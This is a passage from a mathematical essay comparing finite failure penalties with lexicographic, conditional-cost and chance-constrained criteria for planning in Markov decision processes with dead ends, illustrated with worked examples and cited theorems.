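In their example, the penalty applies only at the dead end. With D = 10, an agent that could give up in any state would do so at the start, because that costs less than either policy. With this option, the risky policy is never the best choice, whatever the penalty. Each of its runs costs either 25 or 5 + D. If D is below 20, both amounts are greater than D, so giving up at the start costs less. If D is 20 or more, both are greater than 20, so the safe policy costs less. The same reasoning rules out any policy whose successful runs cost more on average than those of another policy that is certain to succeed. At D = 10, however, the option to give up raises the agent's failure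 rate from 60% to 100%.

Requiring a minimum probability of success limits the bias but does not remove it. Suppose failure costs nothing beyond the first step, so the risky policy costs 0.4 × 25 + 0.6 × 5 = 13, and the planner requires a 70% chance of success. Choosing between the two policies by a fair coin toss meets the requirement exactly and costs 16.5 on average, which is less than the safe policy. *Planning with Formal Reachability Guarantees in Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead-Ends* (Roche, Chanel and Watanabe, 2026) finds this bias in planning methods that let the agent give up without penalty.

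A large penalty for failure can make a required success probability irrelevant. Roche and colleagues combined the two on a tireworld map with 1,302 states. With a penalty of 100, the planner always returned a policy that was certain to succeed, however low the requirement. With a penalty of 50, the success probability was about 0.94 even when the requirement was only 0.15. The success probability varied with the requirement only when the penalty was 5 or 20.

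### Should money spent before a failure count?

Roche and colleagues trace the bias to averaging over all runs. They argue that if a firefighting drone crashes after ten seconds, those ten seconds have done nothing to put out the fire. The operator cares about how often drones fail and how fast the successful ones arrive, so a short failed flight should not improve a policy's score. They therefore minimise the conditional cost, subject to a required probability of success. In the example above, the conditional cost is 20 for the safe policy and 25 for the risky one, so the safe policy correctly ranks first.

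Trevizan and colleagues count the cost of failed runs, and they present this as a merit of their MCMP criterion, which "accurately accounts for the cost and risk of reaching dead-ends". The concert example supports counting that cost, since the traveller pays the airline fare whether or not they make the connection.

In the example, the risky policy benefits because a failed run avoids the cost of the later steps. Counting the 5 units spent before each failure reduces this benefit. If the planner ignored those units but still charged the penalty of 10, the risky policy would cost 0.4 × 25 + 0.6 × 10 = 16, and its advantage would grow. Conditional cost avoids the bias because it excludes failed runs from the average.

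Conditional cost can also reward failure because a policy can lower it by giving up on slow runs. The policies that Roche and colleagues compute can take into account how much a run has already cost. Their algorithm finds these policies by repeatedly minimising a score that is zero for a failed run and equal to the cost minus a constant for a successful one. A run that would reach the goal at a cost above the constant therefore gets a better score if it crashes. Only the required success probability limits how many slow runs the policy can abandon. On the tireworld map, with a required success probability of 2%, their method and the penalty method both returned policies that succeeded 2% of the time. The conditional cost was 28.4 under their method and 39.8 under the penalty method.

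## The penalty above which the two criteria choose the same policy

With a penalty of 20 minutes, the robot at the loading dock takes the corridor, which is also the lexicographic choice. It does the same at every higher penalty, because the landing and giving up both fail more often, so raising the penalty makes them worse relative to the corridor. More generally, Kolobov and colleagues state in Theorem 7 of their 2012 paper that every problem of the kind they study has a smallest finite penalty above which the finite-penalty and lexicographic criteria have the same set of optimal policies.

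According to the proof sketch, as the penalty grows, any policy with less than the highest probability of reaching the goal ends up with a higher expected cost than the lexicographic optimum. The sketch explains why a threshold exists but doesn't give its value. When there are finitely many policies, a few lines of algebra give the value. A problem with finitely many states and actions has only finitely many deterministic policies whose action depends on the current state alone.

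### Deriving the threshold

Let f_min be the smallest failure probability that any policy achieves, and let lex be a policy that the lexicographic criterion ranks first, with ties broken by running cost. Then f(lex) = f_min, and no other policy with that failure probability is cheaper. Compare lex with a policy π that fails more often. Lex has the lower total if

c(lex) + D·f_min < c(π) + D·f(π).

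Collecting the costs on one side and dividing by f(π) − f_min, which is positive, gives

D > (c(lex) − c(π)) / (f(π) − f_min).

The numerator is how much less π costs per run than lex, and the denominator is how many more failures π causes per run. The ratio is therefore the extra cost of lex for each failure it prevents. The threshold penalty D\* is the largest of these ratios over all policies that fail more often than lex. If the largest ratio is negative, lex costs less than every policy that fails more often, and D\* is zero.

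Suppose that D is greater than D\*. Then D is greater than every ratio, so lex has a lower total than every policy that fails more often. The remaining policies all fail with probability f_min and have the same expected penalty, D·f_min, so the policies with the lowest total are those with the lowest running cost, which are exactly the lexicographic optima.

Suppose that D\* is positive and D is less than D\*. The inequality above is then reversed for the policy with the largest ratio, so this policy has a lower total than lex, and lex is not optimal. No penalty smaller than D\* can therefore serve as the threshold. At D = D\* the two totals are equal, so both policies are optimal under the finite-penalty criterion, although the lexicographic criterion chooses only lex.

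The give-up option only adds policies to the list. The robot at the dock, without a lift, has these ratios:

landing: (10 − 4) / (0.5 − 0.01) ≈ 12.2

giving up at the dock: (10 − 0) / (1 − 0.01) ≈ 10.1

giving up in the corridor: (10 − 2) / (1 − 0.01) ≈ 8.1

The threshold is therefore about 12.2 minutes. This is a very small penalty for a fall down the stairs, and it is enough only because the safer route takes six minutes longer. If the building has the 30-minute lift, the lift becomes the lexicographic optimum. The corridor is 20 minutes faster than the lift but adds 0.01 to the risk, so D\* rises to 20 / 0.01 = 2,000 minutes. The threshold depends on which policies are available, and it can change a great deal while the harm of a fall stays the same.

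D\* can be enormous when policies differ very little in risk. Suppose that the lift cable breaks once in a billion rides and that the ramp is perfectly safe but takes 45 minutes, 15 more than the lift. The lexicographic criterion selects the ramp. A finite penalty leads to the same choice only if it exceeds 15 minutes divided by one billionth, which is 15 billion minutes, or about 28,500 years. A finite set of policies always has a smallest nonzero difference in risk, so D\* is finite, but an infinite set may have no smallest difference.

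Kolobov's 2013 dissertation gives a full proof of a related theorem, with an explicit penalty that is large enough. This penalty is the range of possible running costs divided by the smallest amount by which any policy falls short of the highest goal probability. If all costs are positive, the range runs from zero to the largest expected running cost of any policy from any state. For the robot, this gives 10 / 0.49 ≈ 20.4 minutes without the lift and 30 / 0.01 = 3,000 minutes with it. Both values exceed D\* because the bound combines the largest possible saving with the smallest difference in risk, which may belong to different policies.

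Kolobov's bound applies to every starting state, whereas the formula for D\* applies to only one. A planner who needs the right policy from every state therefore has to take the largest D\* over all starting states.

### A three-state problem and a factory

To show what can go wrong at or below the threshold, Kolobov and colleagues use a problem with a start, a goal and a dead end. A safe action costs 3 and always reaches the goal. A risky action costs 1 and is equally likely to reach the goal or the dead end. The threshold is

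D\* = (3 − 1) / (0.5 − 0) = 4.

At D = 4, the risky action has a total of 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, the same as the safe one. A planning program that breaks ties arbitrarily may therefore return a policy that always succeeds or one that fails half the time. It returns the safe policy when D is above 4, the risky policy when D is between 2 and 4, and the policy of giving up when D is below 2.

Kolobov and colleagues add that, at or below the threshold, an optimal policy may have an arbitrarily low chance of reaching the goal. Suppose the risky action costs 0.03 and succeeds 1% of the time. The threshold is then 2.97 / 0.99 = 3, and at that penalty the risky action has the same expected cost as the action that never fails.

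The formula works the same way with money. Suppose that a factory can assign a job to a robot, which costs $100 and succeeds 90% of the time, or to a human, who costs $500 and succeeds 95% of the time. If the factory pays these costs whether or not the job succeeds, the threshold is

D\* = (500 − 100) / (0.10 − 0.05) = 8,000 dollars.

Over 20 jobs, the human costs $8,000 more than the robot and prevents one failure on average. If a failure does $2,000 in damage, a factory using the finite-penalty criterion assigns the job to the robot. A factory using the lexicographic criterion assigns the job to the human regardless of the damage, so it acts as if each failure cost more than $8,000.

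If the factory pays only for successful jobs, the expected payments are 0.90 × $100 = $90 for the robot and 0.95 × $500 = $475 for the human, so the threshold is ($475 − $90) / 0.05 = $7,700. The difference is small here, but how failed runs are treated can also determine whether a threshold exists.

### The threshold as the slope of a line

We can picture the formula by plotting each policy as a point, with its failure probability f on the horizontal axis and its running cost c on the vertical axis. All points with the same total T = c + D·f lie on a straight line with slope −D. If we raise such a line from below all the points, keeping its slope fixed, the first point it touches is the best policy.

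A small penalty gives a nearly flat line, which touches the point for the lowest-cost policy. As the penalty grows, the line becomes steeper and touches points further left, where failures are rarer. Every sufficiently steep line touches the lowest of the leftmost points, which is the lexicographic optimum. D\* is the steepest downward slope from this point to any point on its right.

In the three-state problem, the safe action is at (0, 3), the risky action at (0.5, 1) and giving up at (1, 0). The slope is −4 between the first two points and −2 between the last two, so the optimal policy changes at penalties of 4 and 2.

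A vertical line would correspond to an infinite penalty. It touches all the leftmost points, so it can't separate a cheap safe policy from an expensive one. Any tilt away from the vertical favours the cheaper one. This is why a single finite penalty can replace both stages of the lexicographic criterion.

Otsubo (2024), in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability*, objects to finite penalties because the relationship between the penalty and the failure probability of the resulting policy is unclear. Raising the penalty never raises the failure probability of the optimal policy, since a steeper line in the picture never moves the point of contact to the right. But the failure probability falls in steps whose positions depend on the policies available, so Otsubo is right that a planner can't tell the risk from the penalty alone. In the factory, the best choice is to leave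 the job undone if D is below about $111, to use the robot if D is between that and $8,000, and to use the human above $8,000. Raising the penalty from $200 to $7,999 doesn't change the failure rate, but raising it by another $2 halves it.

Some sensible policies are not optimal at any penalty. Suppose the factory can also use a trainee, who costs $400 and succeeds 92% of the time. The trainee is cheaper than the human and more reliable than the robot. But at the trainee's failure probability of 0.08, the line from the robot to the human passes through a cost of $260, well below the trainee's $400, so any line rising from below reaches the robot or the human first.

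The factory can achieve the $260 by assigning each job to the robot with probability 0.6 and to the human with probability 0.4. Otsubo shows that when a planner minimises cost subject to a cap on the failure probability, the optimal policy is a random choice among deterministic policies. With a cap of 8%, this random assignment has the lowest cost the factory can achieve. The lexicographic optimum never has the trainee's problem, because it lies at the end of the lower boundary, where a steep enough line always touches it.

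Choosing at random between two policies does not change D\*, because it gives a point on the segment between them, and a line that runs below both ends of a segment runs below all of it. Some policies that depend on the history of the run also lie on such a segment. If the robot pushes the door once and cuts across the landing if it sticks, the running cost is 1 + ½ × 8 + ½ × 4 = 7 and the failure probability is ½ × 0.01 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.255, which is exactly halfway between the corridor and the landing. The robot could push any number of times before it switches, but all of these policies lie on the same segment, so the threshold stays at 12.2 minutes.

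### Which version of the lexicographic criterion a penalty can match

The derivation breaks ties by running cost, so a large enough penalty selects the MCMP optimum. But Kolobov and colleagues state Theorem 7 for iSSPUDE, which breaks ties by conditional cost, and the theorem is false as stated for that tie-breaking rule.

The counterexample is the pair of policies A and B from the earlier table, which both reach the goal with probability 1/3. The following problem produces the costs in the table. Under policy B, the agent takes one action that costs 4 and reaches the goal a third of the time. Under policy A, it takes an action that costs 7/3 and avoids the dead end a third of the time, followed by an action that costs 3 and always reaches the goal. Every step in the dead end has a positive cost, as the theorem requires. With a penalty, the totals are

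policy A: 10/3 + 2D/3

policy B: 4 + 2D/3.

Policy A has a lower cost than policy B, by 2/3, at every penalty D. Giving up has a lower cost than either policy when D is below 10, and policy A is the only optimum when D is above 10. Under iSSPUDE, however, policy B is the only optimum, and it is not optimal at any finite penalty.

The proof sketch correctly shows that policies with a lower goal probability are not optimal once the penalty is large, but it does not deal with ties among the safest policies. These have equal expected penalties, so the ones with the lowest running cost are optimal. Kolobov and colleagues infer from the theorem that all optimal policies above the threshold have the same conditional cost, but it is their running cost that is equal.

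The example doesn't contradict the weaker theorem in Kolobov's dissertation, which is that above some finite penalty, every optimal deterministic policy has the highest possible goal probability. Policies A and B both have that probability, and the theorem doesn't cover cost.

The mismatch disappears in several common cases. If the safest policies never fail, there are no failed runs to leave out, so running cost equals conditional cost. If only one policy attains the lowest failure probability, there is no tie to break. The two versions also agree if failed runs cost the same on average under all the safest policies, because running cost then ranks those policies in the same order as conditional cost. In the 2012 experiments, a penalty of 500 produced a policy optimal under both criteria on each of the 21 benchmark problems.

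A different way of charging costs would favour policy B. Otsubo uses a model in which each state also records the agent's accumulated cost. The model charges this total when the agent reaches the goal and charges nothing if the agent never does. The expected charge is therefore the conditional cost multiplied by the goal probability, which is 16/9 for policy A and 4/3 for policy B. Policy B's total remains lower after the same penalty is added to both. The $7,700 threshold for the factory comes from this method.

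But this method creates a new problem if the accumulated cost has no upper limit. Suppose the robot at the sticking door has its time counted only on arrival and can give up for a penalty of D. From the dock, a successful run takes another 10 minutes on average. If the robot has already accumulated r minutes, going on has an expected cost of 0.99 × (r + 10) + 0.01 × D, which is more than D when r exceeds D − 10. The robot then gives up, because doing so replaces the accumulated time with the smaller penalty D. However large D is, the door has some chance of sticking for that long, so the robot's failure probability always stays slightly above 0.01. A finite penalty can match the iSSPUDE optimum in this model if the accumulated cost is bounded, or if the planner considers only finitely many policies and none of them depends on the accumulated cost.

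### The same best policy and the same ranking

A penalty above D\* ranks the same policy first as the lexicographic criterion does, but it may rank the other policies in a different order. The factory with the trainee is an example.

| Worker | Failure probability | Running cost | Total at D = 5,000 | Total at D = 10,000 | Total at D = 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.05 | 500 | 750 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
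| Trainee | 0.08 | 400 | 800 | 1,200 | 2,000 |
| Robot | 0.10 | 100 | 600 | 1,100 | 2,100 |

The lexicographic criterion ranks the human first, then the trainee, then the robot. With a penalty of $10,000, the human also comes first, but the robot ranks above the trainee. The penalty must exceed (400 − 100) / (0.10 − 0.08) = 15,000 dollars for the trainee to rank above the robot. If the human were unavailable, a factory with a penalty of $10,000 would use the robot, while the lexicographic criterion would choose the trainee.

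For a finite list of policies, a large enough penalty always reproduces the whole order. Each pair of policies with different failure probabilities has a ratio that the penalty must exceed, and a finite list has a largest ratio.

Once the planner admits random choices, this generally stops being possible. Add a slow action to the three-state problem that always reaches the goal but costs 5. Compare it with a policy that takes the risky action with probability q and the original safe action otherwise. This mixed policy fails with probability q/2 and has a running cost of 3 − 2q. The lexicographic criterion ranks the slow action higher for every positive q, because it never fails. The finite-penalty criterion agrees only if

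5 < 3 − 2q + D·q/2, which means D > 4 + 4/q.

If q is 0.01, the penalty must exceed 404, and if q is one in a million, it must exceed four million. Since q can be arbitrarily small, no finite penalty ranks all these policies correctly. But any penalty above 4 selects the right policy, which is to take the original safe action every time.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a similar result for reinforcement learning. They consider rules that rank policies by combining several rewards. They prove that if a single reward, a number that depends only on the current state and action, ranks all policies in the same order as such a rule, then some weighted sum of the original rewards does too. The finite-penalty criterion is such a weighted sum, with a weight of one on cost and D on failure.

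Skalse and Abate show that no single reward reproduces a lexicographic order if at least two of the original rewards are nontrivial and neither equivalent nor opposite to each other. A trivial reward gives all policies the same score, equivalent rewards rank all policies in the same order, and opposite rewards rank them in reverse order. Without the slow action and the give-up option, the three-state problem has opposite rewards, since the only way to fail less often is to incur a higher cost. Any penalty above 4 then reproduces the entire order, including for policies that choose randomly. With the slow action, the rewards are no longer opposite, because that action adds cost without reducing risk. The theorem concerns discounted rewards, which count for less the later they arrive, while the calculation with the slow action needs no discounting.

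Skalse and Abate call the problem "rather trivial" if the aim is only to make one given policy optimal. For any deterministic policy whose action depends only on the current state, a reward of 0 for the action it takes in each state and −1 for every other action is enough. But constructing this reward requires knowing the policy in advance. The penalty is more useful because a planner can add it to the ordinary costs and find the safest policy by minimising the total.

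Skalse and Abate care about the full order because finding the best policy is often infeasible, for example in robotics. A learning algorithm then ends up with a suboptimal policy, so the reward must also rank the suboptimal policies correctly. This is a fair objection to relying on Theorem 7, which concerns only optimal policies.

A penalty well above D\* offers some protection even so. Suppose a planner finds a policy π whose total is at most ε above the minimum. By the definition of D\*, π can save at most D\*·(f(π) − f_min) in running cost compared with lex, while its additional expected penalty is D·(f(π) − f_min). The difference between these two amounts can't exceed ε, so

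f(π) − f_min ≤ ε / (D − D\*).

For the factory at a penalty of $10,000, an error of $100 allows an excess failure probability of up to 100 / 2,000 = 0.05. The robot reaches this limit. Its total is $100 above the human's, and it fails 10% of the time instead of 5%. At a penalty of $108,000, the same error allows an excess of at most 0.001. Raising the penalty helps less if the planner's error grows with it, as it does for an algorithm that guarantees only a total within, say, 1% of the minimum.

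## When no finite penalty is large enough

With finitely many policies, the threshold penalty is the largest ratio of saving to extra risk, both measured from the safest policy. If there are infinitely many policies, as there are whenever a planner can choose a speed, a distance or a number of repetitions, the ratios may have no largest value, and there may be no safest policy. A finite penalty can also fail with only two actions, if the planner wants to keep the risk under a tolerated level rather than minimize it.

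### No safest policy

Suppose an engineer can inspect a machine any number of times before starting it. Each inspection costs 1 and halves the chance that the machine destroys itself, so n inspections cost n and leave a failure probability of 2⁻ⁿ. The lexicographic criterion has no optimum here, because one more inspection is always safer, but inspecting forever would mean never starting the machine.

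The finite-penalty criterion does have an optimum. With D = 1,000, the total n + D·2⁻ⁿ is 11.91 after eight inspections, 10.95 after nine and 10.98 after ten. The engineer stops after nine, because the tenth inspection costs 1 and lowers the expected penalty by only 0.98. Doubling the penalty adds one inspection, and a penalty of a million leads to 19 inspections.

If the engineer has time for at most 20 inspections, a safest policy exists, and so does a threshold D\*. The twentieth inspection costs 1 and lowers the risk by 2⁻²⁰, so D\* is 2²⁰, or about 1.05 million. With time for 30 inspections, D\* is about 1.07 billion.

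This problem has infinitely many states because each number of completed inspections is a separate state. A problem with finitely many states and actions always has a deterministic policy that attains the lowest failure probability.

### Savings that outrun the risk

A safest policy may exist and still not be optimal at any finite penalty. Suppose a robot passes two shortcuts on its way to the office, each of which saves half a minute. The first wets its wheels, and if it then takes the second, it falls at the end. The robot can't tell the shortcuts apart, can't sense whether its wheels are wet and has no memory, so its policy is a single number x, the probability that it takes each shortcut it meets. It saves x minutes on average and falls with probability x².

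The safest policy is x = 0. Any other x changes the total by D·x² − x relative to this policy, and the change is lowest at x = 1/(2D). With a penalty of 10 minutes, the robot takes each shortcut 5% of the time and falls once in 400 runs. With a penalty of 1,000 minutes, it falls once in four million runs. No finite penalty brings x down to zero, because the ratio of saving to risk is x/x² = 1/x, which grows without limit as x shrinks.

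Now suppose there is only one shortcut, which saves a minute and ends in a fall with probability k. A robot that takes it with probability x saves x minutes on average and falls with probability kx. The ratio of minutes saved to the probability of falling is 1/k for every positive x, so any penalty above 1/k minutes makes the robot avoid the shortcut. If k is 1%, a penalty of more than 100 minutes is enough.

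On a plot of cost against failure probability, the policies for the single shortcut lie on a straight line with slope −1/k. The policies for the pair of shortcuts lie on a curve that becomes vertical at its left end. However large D is, a line of slope −D raised from below first touches this curve slightly to the right of its left end.

The robot with two shortcuts comes very close to the safest policy. Its risk is 1/(4D²), so its expected penalty is 1/(4D), which shrinks towards zero as D grows. In the inspection problem, the risk falls only about as fast as 1/D, so the expected penalty stays between 1 and 2 however large D is.

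### Exact penalty functions

Optimization theorists have studied a more general form of the same problem. They often replace a constraint, such as x ≤ 0, with a penalty for violating it, because problems without constraints are easier to solve. They call the penalty exact if, at some finite size, it gives the solution of the original problem.

Han and Mangasarian (1979), in *Exact Penalty Functions in Nonlinear Programming*, consider penalties of the form α·Q(v), where v is the size of the violation and α is the penalty parameter. They require Q to be zero at v = 0 and to have a positive slope there. The squared violation v² has zero slope there, so a small violation adds almost no penalty, and in general no finite α is large enough. If we treat x ≤ 0 as the constraint for the robot with two shortcuts, its penalty, D·x², has this squared form.

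The size of an exact penalty is linked to the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, which is the rate at which the lowest achievable cost falls as the planner loosens the constraint. With the single shortcut, allowing a risk of ε lets the robot raise x to ε/k, which saves ε/k minutes. The multiplier is therefore 1/k, the same as the threshold penalty. With two shortcuts, a risk of ε allows x = √ε, which saves √ε minutes, or 1/√ε minutes per unit of risk. That rate is 100 for a risk of one in ten thousand and 10,000 for one in a hundred million. It grows without limit as ε approaches zero, so the constraint has no finite multiplier at zero risk.

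For convex problems with suitable constraints, Han and Mangasarian prove that the penalty is exact whenever α is at least the multiplier divided by the slope of Q at zero. With several constraints, a norm of all the multipliers replaces the single multiplier. The theorem assumes that some point satisfies the inequality constraints strictly. A planner who wants the lowest possible risk can't meet this assumption, because no policy has a lower risk.

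A condition called calmness covers this case too. Burke (1991), in *An Exact Penalization Viewpoint of Constrained Optimization*, shows that a finite exact penalty exists at a solution if and only if the problem is calm there. For policies, calmness means that there is some number α with

c(lex) − c(π) ≤ α · (f(π) − f_min)

for every policy π close to the safest one, lex. In words, a small increase in risk buys at most a proportional saving. The single shortcut satisfies this with α = 1/k, and the pair of shortcuts violates it for every α. Burke's theorem is local, so it only guarantees that lex beats its neighbours. For a threshold penalty, the inequality has to hold for distant policies as well, and D\* is then the smallest nonnegative α for which it does.

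Multi-objective optimization makes a similar distinction. A choice is Pareto optimal if no other choice improves one objective without worsening another. It is properly Pareto optimal if, also, no objective can improve at an unlimited rate relative to the losses in the others. For the robot with two shortcuts, x = 0 is Pareto optimal but not properly so. Rentmeesters, Tsai and Lin, in *Theory of lexicographic multi-criteria optimization*, explain how lexicographic optimization differs from optimization restricted to proper Pareto optima.

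### Why finite planning problems are safe

In a linear program, the objectives and constraints are all linear. If the set of allowed solutions is also bounded, some finite penalty is large enough. The set has flat faces and finitely many corners, and any weighted sum of the objectives attains its best value at a corner. The weight on the first objective therefore has to exceed only finitely many ratios of savings to added risk.

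In *Preemptive and nonpreemptive multi-objective programming* (1983), Sherali and Soyster proved the general result for lexicographic linear programs with any number of objectives. As Cococcioni, Pappalardo and Sergeyev state it in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Linear Programming using Grossone Methodology*, if the set of allowed solutions is bounded and not empty, there is a finite M such that the weights 1, 1/M, 1/M² and so on give the lexicographic solution. When failure probability is the first objective and cost is the second, M corresponds to the penalty D.

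Cococcioni and colleagues warn that finding M can take longer than solving the objectives one after another, which needs at most one linear program per objective. They instead propose infinitesimal weights, built from an infinite number called grossone, and adapt the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear programs, to calculate with them. This is a computational counterpart of assigning a fall a penalty of ω, the surreal number. It requires no search for a threshold, because the weight on cost is smaller than any finite weight.

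A planning problem with finitely many states and actions can be treated as a linear program because running cost and failure probability are both linear in the frequencies x(s, a) with which the agent takes action a in state s. The achievable pairs of risk and cost form a region whose lower boundary has straight edges and finitely many corners, and a deterministic policy attains each corner. Loops can make the frequencies arbitrarily large, but if all costs are positive, repeating a loop only adds cost.

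The guarantee for finite problems depends on the agent knowing its state and being free to choose a separate action in each one. The robot with two shortcuts lacks this guarantee, even though its building has only a few states, because it has to use the same probability x in situations that call for different actions. It takes both shortcuts with probability x times x, which is not linear in x. A robot that could sense its wheels would take exactly one shortcut and save half a minute at no risk. Taking the second as well would save another half minute but make a fall certain, so the threshold would be only half a minute, leaving aside the option to give up.

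### Unbounded costs

The guarantee also requires a limit on the possible savings. Suppose a prospector can walk home safely at a cost of 1, or enter a cave that collapses on half of those who go in. A survivor earns 1 for each day in the cave and can go home on any day. A plan to stay n days has a failure probability of 0.5 and a running cost of 0.5 × (1 − n). If failure carries a penalty of D, the plan's total cost is 0.5 × (D + 1 − n), which is less than the safe walk's cost of 1 whenever n exceeds D − 1, however large D is.

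Here the lexicographic criterion has an optimum, walking home, but the finite-penalty criterion has none, because one more day in the cave always lowers the total. This happens in a model with a handful of states because the earnings are a negative cost that the prospector can collect repeatedly. Kolobov's requirement that every policy which may miss the goal has infinite expected cost excludes this model, because a prospector who stays in the cave forever never gets home, yet the cost falls without limit. If all costs are positive, a policy can save at most what the safest policy costs.

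There may be no large enough finite penalty when the safest policy has an infinite expected cost. Suppose a traveller can wait for a safe bus that is certain to come, after one day with probability 1/2, two days with probability 1/4, four days with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possibility adds half a day to the expected wait, so the expected wait is infinite. The traveller could instead take a ferry that leaves at once, takes one day and sinks 1% of the time. If the penalty for sinking is D days, the ferry's expected total is 1 + 0.01D days. The lexicographic criterion selects the bus because it is safer, but the ferry has the lower total at every finite penalty.

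A model with finitely many states can't contain such a bus. If a policy is certain to finish in a finite-state model, the chance that it is still running shrinks geometrically, as it did at the sticking door, so the expected cost is finite.

### Tolerating a set level of risk

Many planners want the policy with the lowest expected cost among those whose failure probability stays below some limit, rather than the lowest possible risk regardless of cost. Theorists model this as a constrained Markov decision process, where the goal is to minimise one expected cost while keeping another within a limit. A finite penalty suits this aim badly, even in very small problems.

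*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two actions. The agent can stay for a reward of 0, or leave for a reward of 1, after which it is certain to fail. The discount factor is 0.1, so anything one step later counts for a tenth as much. If the agent leaves with probability θ, its expected discounted reward and its discounted risk are both 0.1θ. With a risk limit of 0.01, the best policy is therefore the largest θ allowed, 0.1, and the agent deliberately fails one time in ten.

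Now replace the limit with a penalty p for failing. The penalty comes one step after the reward, so it counts for 0.01p, and the agent maximises

0.1θ − 0.01pθ = 0.1θ · (1 − 0.1p).

The best policy is to leave every time if p is below 10, and never to leave if p is above 10. The right policy is optimal only at p = 10, where the expression is zero for every θ and all policies tie, including the one that always fails. These formulas assume the agent chooses only once. If it chose again at every step, the right θ would be 1/11, and all policies would still tie at p = 10.

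The factory from the previous section has the same difficulty without discounting. Under its 8% limit on failures, the best policy was the random mix of robot and human that costs $260 per job. This mix is optimal only at a penalty of $8,000, where the robot alone and the human alone are also optimal. A planning program that returns a deterministic policy would choose one of those two, but the robot alone exceeds the limit and the human alone costs $500.

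### Why strong duality does not help

A theorem called strong duality seems to promise more. For the factory, consider the smallest value over all policies of

c(π) + D · (f(π) − 0.08),

which charges for failures above the limit and gives credit for failures below it. The mix meets the limit exactly, so its value is $260 whatever D is, and the smallest value can't be higher than that. Strong duality means that at some D the smallest value equals the cost of the best policy within the limit. At D = 8,000 the robot's value is 100 + 160 = 260 and the human's is 500 − 240 = 260, so it does.

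The theorem therefore gives the right cost and penalty and guarantees that the right policy is among the optimal ones, but it does not determine which optimal policy an algorithm returns. Massiani and colleagues conclude that, with a positive risk limit, strong duality alone guarantees neither safety nor optimality.

The ties come from the straight edges of the boundary. If the limit falls on a corner, a range of penalties works. With a limit of 10%, the factory should use the robot, and any penalty between about $111 and $8,000 leads to that choice. A curved boundary has no ties. If the robot with two shortcuts may fall 1% of the time, a penalty of 5 minutes selects only x = 0.1. So the curvature that rules out a threshold for the lowest risk makes it easier to match a tolerated level. In both cases, a larger penalty can lead to a different policy, so the planner has to find the right value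 and can't just choose a very large one. A very large penalty in a finite problem keeps the risk within any limit that some policy can meet, but the policy it selects may cost far more than necessary.

Massiani and colleagues explain that a limit of zero is special because it applies to every run, so the agent must never enter a state from which failure is unavoidable. The planner can delete the actions that might lead to such a state and solve an ordinary problem with the rest. This problem has a deterministic optimum, and a large enough penalty keeps the agent from taking the deleted actions.

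They are right to expect penalties to harm optimality when failure is unavoidable and the planner sets a positive limit on its probability. But this doesn't apply to a planner who wants the lowest achievable risk. Even when every policy has some risk, the first stage of the lexicographic method deletes actions and leaves an ordinary problem. In a finite problem with positive costs, a threshold penalty exists whether the lowest failure probability is zero or 30%.

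### Chance constraints in learning

A chance constraint requires the agent to stay within a set of safe states for the whole run with at least a given probability. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019) studies such constraints for agents that don't know the transition probabilities. An agent can estimate from experience how often it leaves the safe set, but it has no direct way to use that estimate to adjust its policy. The paper therefore constrains the average, over all steps, of the probability of being safe at each step. This average has the same form as an ordinary expected reward.

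One way to keep the chance of leaving the safe set during a 100-step run to at most 1% is to limit the average probability of being unsafe to 0.01% per step. The probabilities for the 100 steps then add up to at most 1%, which bounds the chance of ever being unsafe. This limit can be very cautious when failures are permanent. A robot that falls on the first step is unsafe on all 100 steps, so a 1% chance of an immediate fall gives an average of 1% per step, a hundred times the limit.

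Paternain and colleagues prove that the relaxed problem has zero duality gap, so weights on safety and limits on probability give the same set of best trade-offs. But they add that a weight isn't simply related to the resulting probability, and that specifying the limit is often much easier. A weight that is too large can produce an agent that stays safe by never attempting its task.

Their primal-dual algorithm adjusts the penalty weight while the agent learns, so the weight doesn't have to be guessed, though ties can remain a problem. Massiani and colleagues point out that primal-dual algorithms in reinforcement learning typically assume that the solutions they find satisfy the constraints.

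### A required success probability with conditional cost

Roche and colleagues object that lexicographic planners often discard very efficient policies for negligible gains in safety. Their own criterion, the Safety-constrained Conditional-Cost SSP (SCC-SSP), minimizes conditional cost subject to a required success probability. If that probability is the highest achievable, the criterion gives the same result as S3P. If there are no dead ends and the required probability is 1, it reduces to an ordinary SSP.

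The best policies under this criterion may depend on how much a run has already cost. Roche and colleagues show this with a single state and two actions. The slow action costs 5 and reaches the goal 10% of the time; otherwise, the agent can try again. The quick action costs 1 and reaches the goal 60% of the time; otherwise, it leads to a dead end. If the required success probability is 64%, the agent can meet it exactly in several ways.

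| Policy | Success probability | Running cost | Conditional cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow action once, then the quick action if needed | 0.64 | 5.9 | 5.84 |
| Slow action with probability 10/19 at every attempt, otherwise the quick one | 0.64 | 5.9 | 6.13 |
| Only the slow action in 10% of runs, only the quick action in the rest | 0.64 | 5.9 | 8.66 |

Under the first policy, 100 of 1,000 runs reach the goal at a cost of 5. The other 900 runs switch to the quick action, and 540 of them reach the goal at a total cost of 6. The 640 successful runs cost 3,740 in all, an average of 5.84. The other two policies sometimes repeat the slow action many times, so some of their successful runs have very high costs.

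All three policies have the same running cost, so a planner who compares success probability and running cost can't tell them apart. Under running cost, money already spent is the same whatever the agent does next, so it has no effect on the decision. Under conditional cost, that money enters the average only if the run succeeds. The expected contribution of a run that has already cost r is

r × (chance of success from here) + expected further cost, counted only if the run succeeds.

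The larger r is, the more a success raises the average, and the more attractive a quick gamble becomes compared with a slow, safe route. Roche and colleagues prove that r is all the agent needs to know about its past, so it doesn't need to remember which states it visited.

The method for computing these policies relies on the assumptions that costs are whole numbers and that each run has a fixed budget. A run that exceeds the budget counts as a failure. The planner makes a separate copy of each state for each possible total cost so far, so an ordinary planning algorithm can take past costs into account. Under these assumptions, some mixture of at most two deterministic policies is optimal, and the agent picks one of them at random before it starts.

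The algorithm still uses a finite penalty. It raises the reward for success, which has the same effect as raising a penalty for failure, until it finds one policy just below the required success probability and another just above it. It then keeps both policies and calculates how often to use each to meet the requirement, a step that strong duality leaves out. For the factory with a required success probability of 92%, the robot gets a weight of (0.95 − 0.92) / (0.95 − 0.90) = 0.6.

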